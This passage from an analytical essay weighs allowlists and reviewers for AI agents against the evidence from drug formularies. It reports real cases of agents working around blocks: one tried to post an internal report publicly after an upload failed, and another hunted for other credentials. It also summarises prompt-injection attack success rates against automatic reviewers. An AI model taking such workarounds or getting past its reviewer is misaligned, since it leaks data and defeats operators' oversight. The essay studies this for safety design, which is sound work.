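| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% | −3.1 |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% | −2.6 |
| Command and its observed effects | 1.0% | 0% | 3.5 |

Reading the whole conversation made the reviewer warier of all commands, including harmless ones. Showing it what a command would do to the files fixed both problems. When a model predicted those effects instead, the reviewer stopped as much harm but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. So the second premise can be true of agents, but it depends less on having a reviewer than on what the reviewer sees. But many actions have effects that software can't observe in advance. It can show which files a command would change, but not how a customer will react to an email.

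### What the good choices lose

In the example, 19 of every 20 outside choices are good, so a small loss on each can outweigh a large harm that the list only occasionally prevents. Some of that loss is also hard to see because not every outside case reaches the reviewer, as the formula assumes. In the Medicare study, about a quarter of the people who would have taken a restricted drug probably never had a request made for them.

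Suppose an agent likewise drops a quarter of the choices outside its list without asking, whether they are good or harmful. The list then prevents slightly more harm and requires fewer reviews, but many more good choices fail, so the gain per case falls from 2.2 to about 0.5.

The formula also adds together harms and benefits to different people. A rule could prevent 100 units of harm to one group by imposing 90 on another, and the total would be slightly positive. The second group might reasonably object, particularly if they are the sickest, as some of the patients who lost access to their drugs in New Hampshire and Maine were.

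Both problems have partial remedies. A developer can program an agent to escalate every time it would otherwise give up, which no insurer can do with doctors. An operator can also weigh the balance separately for each group of cases and exempt the groups that restriction makes worse off. British Columbia did something like this when it automatically exempted patients with diabetes or asthma. The third premise is strongest where a close substitute exists, as with blood pressure drugs, because *L* is then small. Where there is no substitute, the premise often fails, and the operator should vet the missing action instead of relying on exceptions.

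### Cases that go round the list

Let *w* be the share of outside cases that go round the list and its reviewer, and *X* the extra harm from taking that route instead of the original action. If the same share of good and harmful choices go round, the balance becomes

gain with workarounds = (1 − w) × gain − wX

If workarounds are no worse than the original route (*X* = 0), they reduce the gain but can't turn it into a loss. In the example, the gain falls from 2.2 to 1.6 per case when a quarter of cases use a workaround. But if each workaround also does 10 units of extra harm, having the list is worse than having no list by about 0.9 per case.

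An agent's workaround is often worse than the action it replaces. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The upload was harmless, but publishing the report would have leaked it if auto mode hadn't blocked the attempt. In another case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service started searching for other credentials.

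People also bypass the list by switching off permission checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start this way, so neither a person nor an automatic reviewer checks what the agent does in them. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because tiring prompts were pushing its engineers toward switching the checks off. A stricter list could therefore protect fewer sessions by leading more people to do the same.

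*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) analyzes a related situation, in which one side offers a set of options and the other can reject them all. The first side widens the set mainly to avoid rejection, so it offers less choice when the two sides are more likely to agree, which is the reverse of Holmström's result. An administrator whose programmers can switch off an allowlist is partly in this position, and may have to permit more than seems ideal to keep them using it.

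Operators of agents, however, can close most of these routes. Software outside the model can withhold credentials, block network addresses and prevent users from turning off the checks, whereas a hospital can't stop a surgeon from waiting until 10 p.m. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for an agent with these controls than for a formulary, but many agents lack them.

### Where the comparison with formularies breaks down

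The fifth premise is the weakest, because agents differ from prescribers in ways that affect nearly every term of the formula.

Insurers restrict drugs largely to save money, so the first term of the formula is small for many of those drugs, and studies of formularies mostly measure the second term. Insurers also save money when they refuse a request for an exception, so exception routes for AI agents may not have to work as badly as insurers' do, unless the agent's job is to spend the operator's money, in which case the operator also saves by refusing.

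Agents can submit requests much faster than doctors can, so they are more likely to overload reviewers. Paperwork also doesn't deter them as it deters doctors. Brot and colleagues estimate that prior authorization deters as much drug use as raising the price of each prescription by $441, far more than the paperwork costs. They describe the form partly as an "ordeal", because a doctor who bothers to complete it probably believes the patient needs the drug. An agent can complete the form with almost no effort, so its request is no evidence of need. Brot and colleagues also cite a study of physical therapy in which most of the benefit of such rules came from the monitoring rather than the ordeal. If that is also true of drugs, reviewing agents' requests loses less of its benefit without the ordeal than it seems.

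A hard limit is more valuable for copies of one agent than for people, partly because the copies can all make the same error at once. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per day of making a certain mistake. There will be about one mistake a day, and almost never more than five. If 1,000 copies of an agent share a flaw that something triggers on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but years pass without a failure and then all 1,000 fail together. An estimate of *b* from ordinary days would be zero. A reviewing model may also share the agent's blind spots, and the version of auto mode that Anthropic first described used a Claude model to check Claude's actions. Copies are also easier to correct, since one change to the allowlist protects all of them immediately, while a hospital would have to persuade 1,000 doctors.

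**Hostile inputs.** In medicine, *b* depends on doctors' judgment. An attacker who can plant text in what an agent reads can raise *b* deliberately, and will look for harmful actions that the reviewer tends to approve. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make 720 such attempts on each of several models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% succeeded when the model had unrestricted access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on, so that mode stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so the Claude reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. Formularies offer no evidence about such attacks. The argument for the list itself is still stronger here than in medicine, because planted text cannot change a fixed limit.

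**Reversibility.** A doctor can stop a drug but can't take back the doses a patient has swallowed. Some agent actions are easier to undo than that, and others can't be undone. *Shall We Approve?* tested a system that shows an agent what its command changed and leaves the agent to reverse it. The agent did so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs. Harm remained in the other 36 (35.3%), about four times the rate when approval came before the action. In another comparison, this system left slightly more harm than no check (21.2% against 19.7%), because a credential can't be recalled once an agent has sent it. A system that provisionally allows an agent's actions therefore shouldn't depend on the same agent to undo them.

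A doctor has a professional duty to the patient and can argue, appeal or complain about the list itself. An agent may have no comparable duty to the customer or patient, so a refusal may end the matter. The danger that a needed request is never made is therefore greater with agents, unless the developer trains them to escalate or lets the affected person ask directly, as Medicare does. Duty also leads some doctors to exaggerate, so an agent without it might make more honest requests. But training agents to finish tasks also gives them an incentive to slant their requests.

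On balance, formularies are reasonable evidence of how an AI agent's refusals and delays would hurt people and how reviewers would behave when busy, but poor evidence of how much harm its allowlist would prevent, which someone has to measure for each agent.

### Three agents

In the first example, the shop's refund agent, we assume that 15% of claims above $50 without a photo are false. Paying a false claim costs the shop $80, and a wrongful refusal costs the customer $80. The manager catches 80% of false claims and approves 95% of honest ones. Each review costs $2, and the delay costs an honest customer $1. The limit, which sends these claims to the manager, then saves about $3.40 per claim compared with letting the agent pay. If a photo lowers the share of false claims to 2%, the limit loses about $5.60 per claim, so the shop should let the agent pay.

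This result depends on counting the customer's loss. A shop that counted only its own money would treat each wrongful refusal as $80 saved and put the gain on claims without a photo at about $10.20 instead of $3.40. It would also have less reason to improve the manager's decisions, since mistakes against customers would look like profit.

For a coding agent, the formula can show how common harmful choices must be for review to be worthwhile. Suppose a harmful command destroys 500 minutes of work. Anthropic's automatic reviewer stopped 89% of the planted commands and blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. A wrong block usually leads to one retry, which we assume takes a minute. If the delay and the resources used for the review are each equivalent to three seconds of work, review is worthwhile when more than about 1 in 4,300 choices outside the allowlist is harmful. The human testers stopped only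 13.6% of the same commands. If a person approves every harmless request but keeps the agent waiting for a minute and spends 12 seconds on each request, review is worthwhile only when more than about 1 in 58 of these choices is harmful.

So the same list can be worthwhile with one reviewer and not with another. Anthropic's records of real sessions are consistent with this. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users. Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who actually checks every command. For changes to a live database, where *H* could be a hundred times larger, review by a careful person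 still justifies the delay.

The third case is an imaginary agent that orders treatment in an emergency department. A patient is in shock and needs a drug that isn't on the agent's list. The values are the same as in the first example, except that a delay now counts as a harm of 20 and going without the drug as a harm of 80. Review does about 20.7 more harm per case than it prevents, and would break even only if nearly 23% of the agent's choices outside the list were harmful. The rate could well be that high for an untested agent, in which case neither letting it act alone nor making it wait for a distant reviewer is acceptable.

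If a doctor is at the bedside, the loss from delay might return to 1. The loss when the doctor refuses a drug might return to 10, because the patient gets another treatment. That would restore the net gain of 2.2 with the same agent and list. A hospital that can't provide a doctor could instead vet a few bridging treatments in advance. If it can do neither, the agent isn't ready to treat patients in shock, even if its list works well for other patients.
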